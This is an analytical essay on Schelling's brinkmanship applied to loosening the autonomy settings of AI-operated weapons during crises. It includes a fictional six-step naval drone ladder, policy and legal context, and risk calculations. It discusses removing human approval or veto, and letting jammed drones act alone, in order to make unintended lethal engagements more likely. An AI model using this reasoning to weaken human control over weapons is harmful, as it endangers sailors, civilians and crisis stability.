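# Adjusting the autonomy of AI-operated forces to raise shared risk in a crisis

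## Shared risk as a means of pressure in a crisis

Brinkmanship is deliberately raising the chance of a disaster that would harm both sides of a dispute, to make the other side give way first. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union could pressure each other when neither could sanely start a nuclear war. The pressure came from shared risk, a chance of disaster that both sides bear, whoever causes it.

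Some weapons can now select and engage targets without waiting for a person. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, gives the example of the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which a crew can set to engage incoming missiles automatically. An AI-operated force's autonomy setting is the adjustable limits on what it may do without a human decision. These limits apply alongside the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when, where and against whom it may use force. A looser setting plausibly raises the chance that a machine fires without any leader wanting it to. If so, a government that cannot credibly threaten war might gradually loosen the setting during a crisis, let its adversary see the danger grow, and offer to tighten it again in return for a concession.

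### The threat that leaves something to chance

A state may threaten nuclear war unless a rival withdraws from some territory. If each can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, carrying out the threat would lead to the threatening state's own destruction. Both governments know this, so the target state (the one under pressure) has good reason to think the threat is a bluff and refuse to withdraw. The standing example was West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany, surrounded by far larger Warsaw Pact forces. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the period in the Texas National Security Review, describes the difficulty American planners had in saying what the president would do if those forces destroyed an American division on the autobahn to the city.

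The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He began with the ordinary rule that a threatener should say they will act, not that they may, because "may" admits that the choice is still open and that they might prefer to do nothing. He made an exception for a threat whose execution the threatener does not fully control, which takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." He called this the threat that leaves something to chance. The uncertainty must come from outside the threatener's will, for example from an accident, a false alarm, a third party, or the imperfect way governments make decisions under pressure. A state that would never choose nuclear war can therefore still believably take a step that makes one slightly more likely.

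The usual illustration is a pair of climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge or, in Pauly and McDermott's version in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), stand on one foot and dance about on loose gravel. The other must then reckon with the risk of a slip that kills both. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, where a person standing on it runs some risk of slipping all the way down. On a sharp edge, a person could stand safely until he decided to jump, so the only threat would again be one that nobody believes. The slope is also irregular, so neither the person on it nor the onlookers can be quite sure how great the risk is, or how much a few more steps add.

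In such a contest, the outcome should depend on resolve, meaning how much risk or loss each state will accept rather than concede. Pauly and McDermott describe the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in these terms. John F. Kennedy's naval quarantine created a risk of shots at sea. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a missile fired without Moscow's authorisation shot down another over Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to let the danger continue.

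To raise the shared risk of war, a government has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure of keeping control. It cannot simply announce, in Schelling's example, that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Schelling's list of ways to raise the risk included new weapons, larger deployments, headstrong allies and breaches of earlier limits. A looser autonomy setting for AI-operated forces would be a natural addition. Surviving one round does not discredit the threat, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not show that the revolver is harmless.

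Shared risk can put pressure on a government only if unintended war is a real possibility. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a scholarly exchange on international security, identifies that assumption as the basis of Schelling's strategy, and historians have grounds to question it. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis but that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This record weakens the assumption less than it seems to, because a small chance of nuclear war could frighten a government even if such a war has never happened. But there is no historical frequency from which to estimate that chance.

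### Deterrence, compellence and unintended escalation

A deterrent threat is meant to keep an adversary from starting something, while a compellent threat is meant to make it do something or stop what it is doing. Schelling explained the difference with two cars. If I park across your road, you decide whether we collide. If you are in my way and I want you to move, I have to arrange to hit you unless you do, which is harder.

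Compellence therefore tends to mean applying the pain until the other side acts. Nobody would start a certain disaster on those terms, but they might create a moderate risk of one. Schelling gave the example of a 1 per cent chance of disaster for each week in which the adversary fails to comply. He also described a passenger in a boat who wants his companion to row. The passenger can't believably threaten to capsize the boat and drown them both, but he can believably rock it so that it may tip over. The danger in such cases begins at once, so too large a risk can set off the disaster before the target state has had time to comply. The probability must therefore be small, and how small can be calculated.

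Adjustable autonomy is mainly a tool for compellence. The coercing state loosens the setting now and keeps it loose until it gets what it wants. A state can also use it to deter, by making known that its forces will move to a looser setting if the adversary crosses some line. This is less demanding for everyone, because it creates no new danger unless the adversary crosses that line.

The disaster itself can come about in more than one way. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force, separates three mechanisms:

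- Deliberate escalation: a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain.
- Inadvertent escalation: a state acts on purpose but misjudges how the adversary will see the act. In 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and their commanders dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war. It did.
- Accidental escalation: something happens that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

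From here on, "unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation. An autonomous force could cause either kind. Escalation would be accidental if a drone mistook an airliner for a bomber, and inadvertent if a drone followed its orders but sank a warship in waters the adversary thought were off limits.

Threats cannot deter accidents or misjudgements, as RAND notes, because nobody chooses them. Much of the pressure in Schelling's scheme comes from this. A target state can answer a threat of deliberate war with a threat of its own, but a counter-threat cannot make a sensor less likely to misread a radar return. It can at most persuade the coercing state to reduce the machines' autonomy. RAND also counts relaxing rules of engagement as a form of escalation, so the target may treat an increase in autonomy as a hostile act before any machine has fired, and respond to the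 provocation as much as to the risk.

### How a state can choose to lose control

Using shared risk as a means of pressure seems contradictory. If the coercing state controls the danger, the target can assume that it will stop short of catastrophe. But a state that does not control the danger can hardly use it as an instrument of policy.

The state chooses the probability of war and leaves the outcome to chance. Schelling's ideal device was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner fixes the odds, shows them to the adversary, and starts the box. The wheel spins once a day, and if it lands on the wrong number, the box provokes total war. The owner cannot stop it until the adversary has met his demands. He never decides on a particular day to go to war, and the more automatic the box is, the less the adversary gains by testing his nerve. An autonomy setting would divide the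 decision in a similar way. Leaders would decide that patrol drones may fire on certain kinds of contact without asking, but they would not decide whether an ambiguous contact on a given night meets the criteria.

The analogy is weaker at the highest levels of escalation. The political scientist Robert Powell objected that if leaders remain in control of escalation, no rational leader takes the final step, so only accidents and irrationality leave anything to chance. Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders keep a choice, since without a doomsday machine someone must still decide to use nuclear weapons after an accident or false alarm. But they argue that the danger is still real, because leaders overreact to accidents, lose their self-control when humiliated or provoked, and misread acts by people they do not control.

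If they are right, a conventional autonomous force gives the coercing state much more control over the chance of an incident than over the chance of a catastrophe. A machine may decide to fire the first shot, but whether a major war follows still depends on frightened or angry people in two capitals. Changing the force's autonomy settings does not control how those people react.

### The argument in five premises

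The case for adjustable autonomy as a source of pressure needs all of the following to hold.

1. Changing the autonomy setting changes the shared risk.
2. The steps are small, and the coercing state knows their effects.
3. The target state can perceive them.
4. The target state responds by yielding.
5. The coercing state can lower the setting once the target has yielded.

It does not need them all equally. The link between the autonomy setting and the risk has to be real, because a looser setting that did not increase the shared danger would be just another announcement.

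A coercing state can make do with a rough estimate of how much a given change of autonomy setting changes the risk, just as people can exert pressure on Schelling's slope without being able to measure it. But it needs some confidence that the step carries no more risk than it would itself accept for the stakes in dispute. A step that turns out weaker than expected wastes a threat, but one that turns out much stronger may start the war.

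The target state also needs only a rough sense of the risk. The adversary in the black box thought experiment knows the exact odds. A real target state has to notice that the danger has grown, connect it with the coercing state's demand, and see that yielding would reduce it, but it does not need to know exactly what changed in the software.

The coercing state raises the shared risk to make the target state yield, and no other response serves that purpose, although the coercing state needs only a good likelihood of success. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) gives one reason the target might yield. When the danger comes from something outside both governments, the crisis may be less of a test of wills, and backing down may do less harm to a state's reputation. But the target can instead give its own AI-operated forces more autonomy, which raises the shared risk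 without any concession.

At least for compellence, a state must be fully able to lower the autonomy setting. A compellent threat includes a promise that the pressure will stop if the target complies, and a target that expects the danger to continue regardless gains nothing by complying. Leys imagines a case in which American attack submersibles that have lost contact with their commanders sink a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire, and China breaks off the talks.

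This requirement is hard to reconcile with Schelling's own advice. He preferred risks that the threatener could not call off, so that only the adversary's withdrawal would end them. Otherwise the adversary may hold firm and hope that the threatener backs down. An adversary can try to outlast an autonomy setting that an officer can lower with a single order. Ideally, the owner would be unable to rein in the force while the adversary resisted, but able to do so promptly afterwards. Schelling stipulated both properties for his box, but a military would have to engineer them and convince its adversary that it had done so.

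### Existing work and declared policy

Very little writing deals with this argument directly. Leys, a law student with a background in security studies, complained in 2018 of a "glaring lack" of attention to how autonomous weapons might affect the behaviour of the states that adopt them. He came close to the subject with what he called a doomsday device approach, in which the United States would position autonomous weapons in South Korea, program them to strike if enough North Korean troops crossed the border, and have them cut off contact with American commanders at that moment. He warned that a glitch or a large exercise could trigger the system. But his device is a trip wire meant to make intervention certain, and it has no intermediate settings.

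Sterbenz and Trager's *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (2019) examines what autonomous weapons mean for coercive diplomacy, and Sacks's *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (2023) considers them in the context of US–Chinese rivalry. Defence in Depth's *AI Arms and Influence* (2019) uses Schelling's image of roped climbers to discuss AI. Formal theorists have also developed Schelling's idea without reference to AI. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war that may set off an accidental nuclear exchange. In the model, investment in conventional arms changes the balance of power and also affects how long the fighting lasts, which changes the likelihood of an accident.

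In the most direct application of Schelling to AI-enabled warfare, Johnson argues that the risks of exploiting chance in this way rule out any likely bargaining benefit. He also says that his argument, like Schelling's, is mostly deductive. He is mainly concerned with nuclear crises and the automation of nuclear command, so his conclusion does not settle what effect a modest change in a conventional force's autonomy setting would have. On the wider question of AI and stability, Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI has entered the nuclear domain too recently for anyone to assess its effect empirically.

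Government declarations point away from such a policy, at least for nuclear weapons. Horowitz records that France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Russia is not among the four. An article in War on the Rocks, written after the New START treaty between Washington and Moscow expired, raises the concern that Russia could automate the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not report that Russia has announced such a policy.

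These pledges do not cover the conventional drones and missile batteries that adjustable autonomy would mainly rely on. Leaders may not want the policy for those weapons either, because, according to Horowitz, they dislike limiting their own options when a conflict may escalate. Public statements are in any case a poor guide to this kind of threat. Schelling did not expect a government to tell its enemy that its strategy included not fully controlling its own actions, and a state that gave its machines more autonomy to frighten an adversary could always describe the change as a defensive precaution.

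## What can be adjusted in an AI-operated force

The first premise is that changing the autonomy setting changes the shared risk. The setting has several parts, and a government can loosen one while it tightens another. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, quotes American policy, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." That definition sorts weapons into two groups, but a commander in a crisis has many more than two options.

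### The dimensions of an autonomy setting

At least seven limits make up the setting, and a military can change each of them separately.

- Human approval or human veto: under approval nothing fires until a person agrees, and under veto the system fires unless a person stops it. A force can also operate with neither. A veto is worth only as much as the time and information the operator has to use it.
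- Permitted targets: the force may engage only incoming missiles, or also uncrewed aircraft, or also boats, warships and aircraft with people aboard.
- Area and duration: a drone may patrol its own side's waters for an hour, or a disputed strait for three days.
- Evidence of hostile intent: the rules may demand that the other side has fired, or they may accept a radar lock, a fast approach or an ignored warning.
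- Behaviour when communications fail: a drone that loses its link may go home, wait, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or look for new targets.
- Numbers released: more machines on patrol mean more encounters.
- Types of weapon: a machine gun and an anti-ship missile do very different damage in the same mistaken encounter.

Many combinations of these limits cannot be ranked from tight to loose, because one is clearly looser than another only if it is at least as loose on every limit and looser on at least one. For example, one force might need human approval for every shot but carry anti-ship missiles along an adversary's coast, while another fires without approval but only with guns, only at missiles, and only within two kilometres of its own ships. Neither is looser overall, and most people would guess that the first is more dangerous even though the second is more autonomous.

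As a hypothetical example, suppose a force meets 20 ambiguous contacts a day, its software wrongly classes one in 1,000 as hostile, and its operators catch nine in ten of those errors. The expected number of wrongful shots is 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.002 a day, or about one in 500 days. Removing the operators raises it to 0.02 a day, or one in 50 days. Keeping the operators and moving the patrol to waters with ten times as many contacts raises the rate by the same amount, but may affect the shared risk very differently, because a wrongful shot outside the adversary's main port is more likely to start a war than one beside the coercing state's own ships.

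The limits also affect one another. Requiring human approval offers little protection if a drone may act alone once its link fails, because jamming the link then removes the human from the decision. A target state that jammed such drones to protect itself would in effect be giving them more autonomy.

### Selectable modes in existing air defences

Militaries have built air defences with selectable autonomy for decades, because an incoming missile may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Public descriptions of the main American systems agree on the outline, though the exact modes differ between versions. The Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles, can search, track and fire by itself, or track a target and wait for an operator's order to fire. Patriot, a ground-based missile system used against aircraft and ballistic missiles, has a semi-automatic mode, in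 which an operator must start each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the battery engages targets that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. These two modes correspond closely to human approval and human veto.

Aegis, the combat system that links radar and missiles on many American warships, comes closer to a full autonomy setting. Its crew can enter "doctrine statements", which set conditions such as a contact's speed, altitude, range, bearing and identity, and choose how the system responds to contacts that meet them. It can alert the crew, prepare an engagement and wait, or launch without further human action in the mode called Auto-Special. A captain can therefore allow automatic fire at fast, low contacts from one direction and require approval for everything else.

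Existing defenses on ships and bases show that fine-grained, reversible changes to a weapon's autonomy are technically ordinary. They are weaker evidence that such changes could put pressure on an adversary. Crews give these weapons more autonomy because they expect an attack, and the usual targets are missiles already heading for the ship or base, so an adversary that does not attack has fairly little to fear. Armed drones roaming a disputed strait, by contrast, would endanger even an adversary that was only sailing past.

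### Rules for crews, rules in software and delegated decisions

A navy that wants its forces to react sooner to approaching boats can tell human crews that they may now fire at 500 metres instead of 250. The crews have to interpret the order, so some will fire at once and others will wait to see whether the boat turns away. That discretion can prevent a disaster. When a Soviet early-warning system indicated an incoming American nuclear attack in 1983, the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz counts this as the most prominent public case of a machine error nearly setting off a nuclear war.

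The navy can instead write the 500-metre rule into the drones' software and keep an operator to approve each shot. The new rule takes effect as soon as the drones receive it, and every drone applies it the same way, even in cases the navy never considered, such as a fishing boat drifting towards the patrol with a dead engine. The operator may still notice the mistake.

Or it can leave the distance at 250 metres and stop requiring the operator's approval, which is delegation. The criteria for firing stay the same, but the operator can no longer reject the system's decision before it fires.

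Delegation comes closest to Schelling's black box, whose owner sets the odds and then makes no further decision. Relaxed orders to human crews also leave something to chance, because crews get tired, afraid and misjudge situations, and governments could issue such orders long before drones existed. Software mainly gives leaders more control over the change. They can make it small, apply it across the whole force at once, and not worry that a cautious captain will ignore it.

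A government can also delegate decisions to software outside the drone. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs a whole force should itself count as an autonomous weapon. If only the drone counts, a government could keep a pilot at the controls of every aircraft while a program chose what each pilot attacked. A human would still formally approve each attack, but might spend only a few seconds confirming the program's choice.

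### Tripwires and automatic launch

An adjustable setting differs from a tripwire, which ties the response to a specific act by the adversary. Barring a malfunction, the weapons Leys imagined would not endanger North Korea as long as it stayed on its own side of the border. A patrol with loosened controls creates some danger every day it continues, even if the target state does nothing. Using adjustable autonomy for deterrence falls between the two, because crossing the line would raise the risk of war without making war nearly certain.

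Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War, is the best-known attempt at automatic nuclear launch. Scholars disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to Horowitz, most accounts describe a system that would detect a nuclear attack, notify the Soviet General Staff and check for a response. If none came, the system itself would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to pass on the order to strike the United States. The American Emergency Action Message system had a narrower role. A human had to activate it, and it then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

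Perimeter is a poor model for adjustable autonomy because its purpose was to make retaliation certain. A state with that goal wants no launch until an attack has happened, so any chance of an accidental launch is a defect. A state using shared risk as pressure, however, needs some chance of an accident and wants to choose how large it is.

### A naval drone force with six settings

A fictional example shows how the dimensions might work together. A coercing state and a target state both claim a strait. The coercing state has 40 armed surface drones, which it controls by radio from a ship, and it wants the target state to withdraw its patrol boats. It has prepared six settings.

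| Setting | What changes | Who can prevent a shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten drones patrol near the home coast with guns. They may fire only at missiles and drones that are attacking them, and they return to port if the link fails. | An operator must approve each shot |
| 2 | The patrol moves into the strait for up to 72 hours at a time. | An operator must approve each shot |
| 3 | The drones fire eight seconds after identifying a target unless an operator stops them. | An operator has a veto |
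| 4 | Small crewed boats become permitted targets. Coming within 500 metres after a radio warning counts as hostile intent. | An operator has a veto |
| 5 | Drones that lose their link stay on patrol and apply the same rules alone. | An operator has a veto while the link works; nobody does when it fails |
| 6 | All 40 drones go out, some with anti-ship missiles. They may fire at a warship that locks a fire-control radar on them. | As at setting 5 |

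The move from 1 to 2 raises the risk because the drones now meet the other side's boats and aircraft, but it doesn't change the machines' authority. The target state would notice this move at once, whereas the move from 2 to 3 happens inside a control room and consists only of delegating authority to the machines.

The move from setting 3 to setting 4 may matter more here than that loss of human approval, which public argument about autonomous weapons tends to focus on. At setting 3 a mistaken shot should destroy only a machine, although a system can misidentify its target, as Patriot's friendly-fire errors in 2003 showed. At setting 4 the drones may kill sailors while following their orders correctly, perhaps because a patrol boat's captain did not hear the warning or did not take it seriously.

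At setting 5 the human role depends partly on the target state, because its jammers can now cut off the operators and might block a recall order. Setting 6 raises the number of encounters and the damage from each. A gun might kill a few people on a small boat, whereas an anti-ship missile could kill a large part of a warship's crew. The target state's leaders would find the missile strike much harder to treat as an accident.

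The six settings can be ranked by risk only because no step tightens anything that an earlier step loosened. A real commander would often tighten some controls while loosening others. If an officer at setting 5 replaced the veto with human approval and sent out the anti-ship missiles at the same time, the table alone would not show whether the force had become more or less dangerous. The numbers 1 to 6 also don't measure how much the risk rises at each step.

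### Autonomous target selection in Ukraine

Software has already selected targets in combat, although the evidence for individual cases is uneven. The opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker with an obvious interest in promoting the drones, said that AI identified the targets within an area that people had selected.

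In a later case, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, and forensic analysis of the wreckage showed that it flew without any link to its operators. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators chose the general area and a class of target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, relaying reporting by the New York Times, adds that the onboard AI reportedly chose the specific object to attack.

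Jamming is a major reason for this. Most drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and CSIS describes them as scrap once electronic warfare cuts that link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, says that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Software could also reduce the number of people needed for a strike. CSIS counts three to six for a typical strike by one small piloted drone.

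Whether fully autonomous drones are already in use depends on the definition. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, find a target and choose how to strike it, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Yet in the same analysis, CSIS urges the United States to hurry because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The safer conclusion is that automatic target recognition is routine there and that some drones complete attacks without a human link, while the fielding of end-to-end autonomy remains in dispute.

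The war in Ukraine shows that the technology behind the argument about shared risk exists, but it shows very little about coercion. Both armies want drones that keep working under jamming, and neither is known to have increased its drones' autonomy in steps to frighten the other into a concession. An unwanted strike also adds less danger during a large war than in a crisis where nobody has fired yet.

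### Who may loosen the setting

Rules of engagement come down through the chain of command, and a subordinate may usually tighten them but not loosen them. Separate policies govern which autonomous weapons a military may develop and field. The American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That wording does not require anyone to approve each shot, so human veto can satisfy it.

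The directive's purpose is harder to reconcile with brinkmanship. It is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2012 version addressed failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks were among the causes it listed. A policy of adjustable autonomy would rely on some of the same failures to make its threat real. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) told the defence secretary he was concerned that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his summary of the existing safeguards: weapons must work as intended, operate within geographical limits, allow termination and resist manipulation by adversaries. Setting 5 in the naval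 example would fit badly with the termination requirement, since a jammed drone might never receive the order to stop.

These limits may not hold in an emergency. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need". A severe crisis would seem to qualify. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole and cites a reported 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet required the review. The review covers development and fielding, so a commander who selects a looser mode on an approved weapon may not need a new review.

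On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to be public.

A company that supplies the software may also try to limit its use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Pentagon has also adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which would let the government choose the setting.

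In mid-2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries were having similar debates. One British official told the Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." The official's concern was keeping up with an enemy in combat, not bargaining. But a government that dropped the requirement for that reason would still have a wider range of autonomy settings to choose from in its next crisis.

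The laws of war apply to these weapons regardless of national policy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A state that widened its drones' targeting criteria to make mistakes more likely could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution. But these rules mainly protect civilians, and much of the risk in a naval crisis falls on warships and their crews. Before any fighting starts, the more relevant rule is the United Nations Charter's ban on the threat or use of force, which governments have often interpreted loosely or ignored.

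The law would be hard to enforce against individuals. Some lawyers hold that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for whatever it does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that once a drone is jammed, only the instructions it received before launch matter for liability, and that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for a killing nobody foresaw. If so, the law applies mostly to the government that approves a looser setting and much less to the officer who implements it.

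A treaty could change this, but states have not agreed to negotiate one. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They gave a group of governmental experts two years and left open whether the result will be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

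The Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Such a ban would nearly prohibit using adjustable autonomy as a threat, because the threat needs some unpredictability to work. Until at least 2028, however, a state that tried this would probably face no international rule written for autonomous weapons.

### Which states have reason to automate

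A government that is permitted to loosen a setting still needs a reason to do so. Horowitz hypothesizes that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less reason it has to accept dangerous automation in return for speed or endurance. That may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of their nuclear systems. Russia has more reason to be interested in uncrewed nuclear platforms, because it regards its conventional forces as inferior and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Its Poseidon project, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear payload, would fit that pattern, though analysts dispute how far it has progressed. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted.

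He adds that autocratic governments also have a domestic motive, because they often distrust their own soldiers. With a robotic force, a few loyal operators at a central post could replace many pilots and crews. This motive applies to conventional forces as well.

Horowitz presents the claim about second-strike confidence as a tendency, other things being equal, and says it will have to be tested against evidence from the coming years. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought the use of AI in neighbouring systems was almost certain.

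Even as a hypothesis, Horowitz's account creates a difficulty for adjustable autonomy. States most need Schelling's solution when both sides have secure second-strike forces, but on this account those states have the least reason to automate dangerously. A state with a vulnerable arsenal would find automation more tempting, but its leaders might also fear that any accident would provoke a first strike they could not survive.

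Horowitz is explaining why a state might automate its nuclear forces to protect them, so the difficulty is not decisive. A secure nuclear power could loosen the setting of its conventional drones to gain leverage in a dispute, and its secure arsenal might make it feel safe enough to try. Its military could well object. Armed forces want weapons that work, as Horowitz says, and officers who have spent years reducing a system's errors are unlikely to welcome an order to make those errors more likely.

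## How much risk a graduated threat needs

A government that overruled its officers and loosened the autonomy setting would still have to decide how much danger to create. According to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), Kennedy faced the same problem over Cuba, where he needed a risk big enough to move Khrushchev but small enough for himself to bear. Both limits can be calculated with simple algebra.

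### The lower and upper limits

Let q be the chance of disaster if the target state holds out to the end of the crisis. If it holds out and nothing goes wrong, it keeps something worth v. If disaster strikes, it loses D. Yielding is worth zero. Holding out is then worth (1 − q)v − qD, and the target does better to yield when that sum is negative, which means when

q > v / (v + D).

The coercing state gains g if the target yields and loses D′ in a disaster. It doesn't know what the target will do, and puts the chance of yielding at p. In the simplest case, disaster can happen only if the target refuses, so the threat is worth pg − (1 − p)qD′ to the state that makes it. That sum is positive when

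q < pg / ((1 − p)D′).

In an invented example, both states value a disputed strait at 1, both would lose 19 in a disaster, and the coercing state thinks the target is 60 per cent likely to yield. The lower limit on the risk is 1/20, or 5 per cent, and the upper limit is 0.6 / (0.4 × 19), or about 7.9 per cent. A threat with a 3 per cent risk would be too weak, and one with a 10 per cent risk would be more dangerous than the coercing state should accept.

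The 60 per cent chance that the target yields to a 6 per cent risk reflects the coercing state's uncertainty about which kind of government it faces. A government with the payoffs above would yield, because the risk exceeds its 5 per cent limit. Another kind would hold out at any risk in this range, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose office if they give way.

The percentages depend on how bad the disaster is compared with the stakes. If it were ten times as bad for both sides, the range would be roughly 0.52 to 0.79 per cent. If the worst outcome were a naval clash in which each side lost only 4, the range would be 20 to 37.5 per cent. So a coercing state has to know which disaster its machines might cause before it can say how much risk it needs.

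The upper limit also moves a great deal with the coercing state's opinion of its opponent:

| Chance that the target yields | Highest risk the coercing state should accept | Usable range |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.5% | None |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5% to 5.3% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 5% to 7.9% |
| 70% | 12.3% | 5% to 12.3% |
| 80% | 21.1% | 5% to 21.1% |

Below a chance of about 49 per cent, no level of risk satisfies both conditions.

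These figures make the threat look better than it is, because they include no loss from a failed threat unless disaster follows. Governments that make demands and then drop them usually lose something, at home or in later disputes. In the 60 per cent case, a loss of 0.55, a little over half the value of the strait, would lower the upper limit to 5 per cent and eliminate the range.

They also assume that a target that will yield does so before anything can go wrong. That suits a deterrent threat, but a compellent threat creates danger as soon as it begins. If the risk is 1 per cent a day and a yielding target takes one day to decide, the upper limit falls from 7.9 to about 6.3 per cent. If the target takes two days, the limit falls below 5 per cent and no range remains.

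Dixit and colleagues, drawing on Soviet records, write that by 25 October 1962 the leadership in Moscow was willing to withdraw its missiles from Cuba in exchange for an American promise not to invade, but had also agreed to look for a better deal. Washington did not know this. A two-day delay is short for a government, but on 27 October, by the usual account, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo near the quarantine line. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

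### Risk that builds up day by day

The hazard rate of a drone patrol is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not yet happened. If the rate stays constant, the total risk over a period is

q = 1 − exp(−rate × days).

At a risk of 1 per cent a day, the total risk passes 5 per cent after about 5 days and 7.9 per cent after about 8, and reaches 25 per cent after 29. A coercing state therefore keeps increasing the total risk even if it leaves the setting unchanged. To stay under 7.9 per cent for a month, it would need a daily risk of no more than about 0.27 per cent.

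Kennedy's advisers worried about this kind of standstill. His televised demand had set no deadline, so the Soviets could stall, and by the Thursday of the second week the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing."

Those totals count from the first day, but a government deciding on day 6 has already survived the first five, so only the risk still ahead should affect its choice. The target must expect to face the 5 per cent risk from that point on if it refuses. At 1 per cent a day, it has to believe that the patrols will continue for at least another five days or so. If it expects them to end after three more days, it faces a risk of only 3 per cent and should hold out. How long the coercing state seems willing to keep the setting loose therefore matters as much as how loose the setting is.

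The coercing state can also reason one day at a time. Another day at 1 per cent risk adds 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 to its expected losses, so continuing is worthwhile only if the target has more than about a 19 per cent chance of yielding that day. That chance probably falls as the crisis goes on, because a government that was ready to yield will tend to have done so already.

### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

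Up to this point only the target has had to decide when to give way. In a real crisis both states are exposed to the same danger and either can quit, so each is trying to outlast the other. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats a crisis in this way. He defines a state's resolve, R, as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail. If w is the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster, then

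R = (w + s) / (w + d).

If the target would lose only the prize by submitting, its resolve equals the lower limit given above, 5 per cent in the example. But if submitting would also humiliate it, adding a loss of 1, its resolve doubles to 10 per cent. That is more risk than the coercing state will accept at a 60 per cent chance of success, so no workable range remains. A public ultimatum could have this effect by making it more humiliating to yield.

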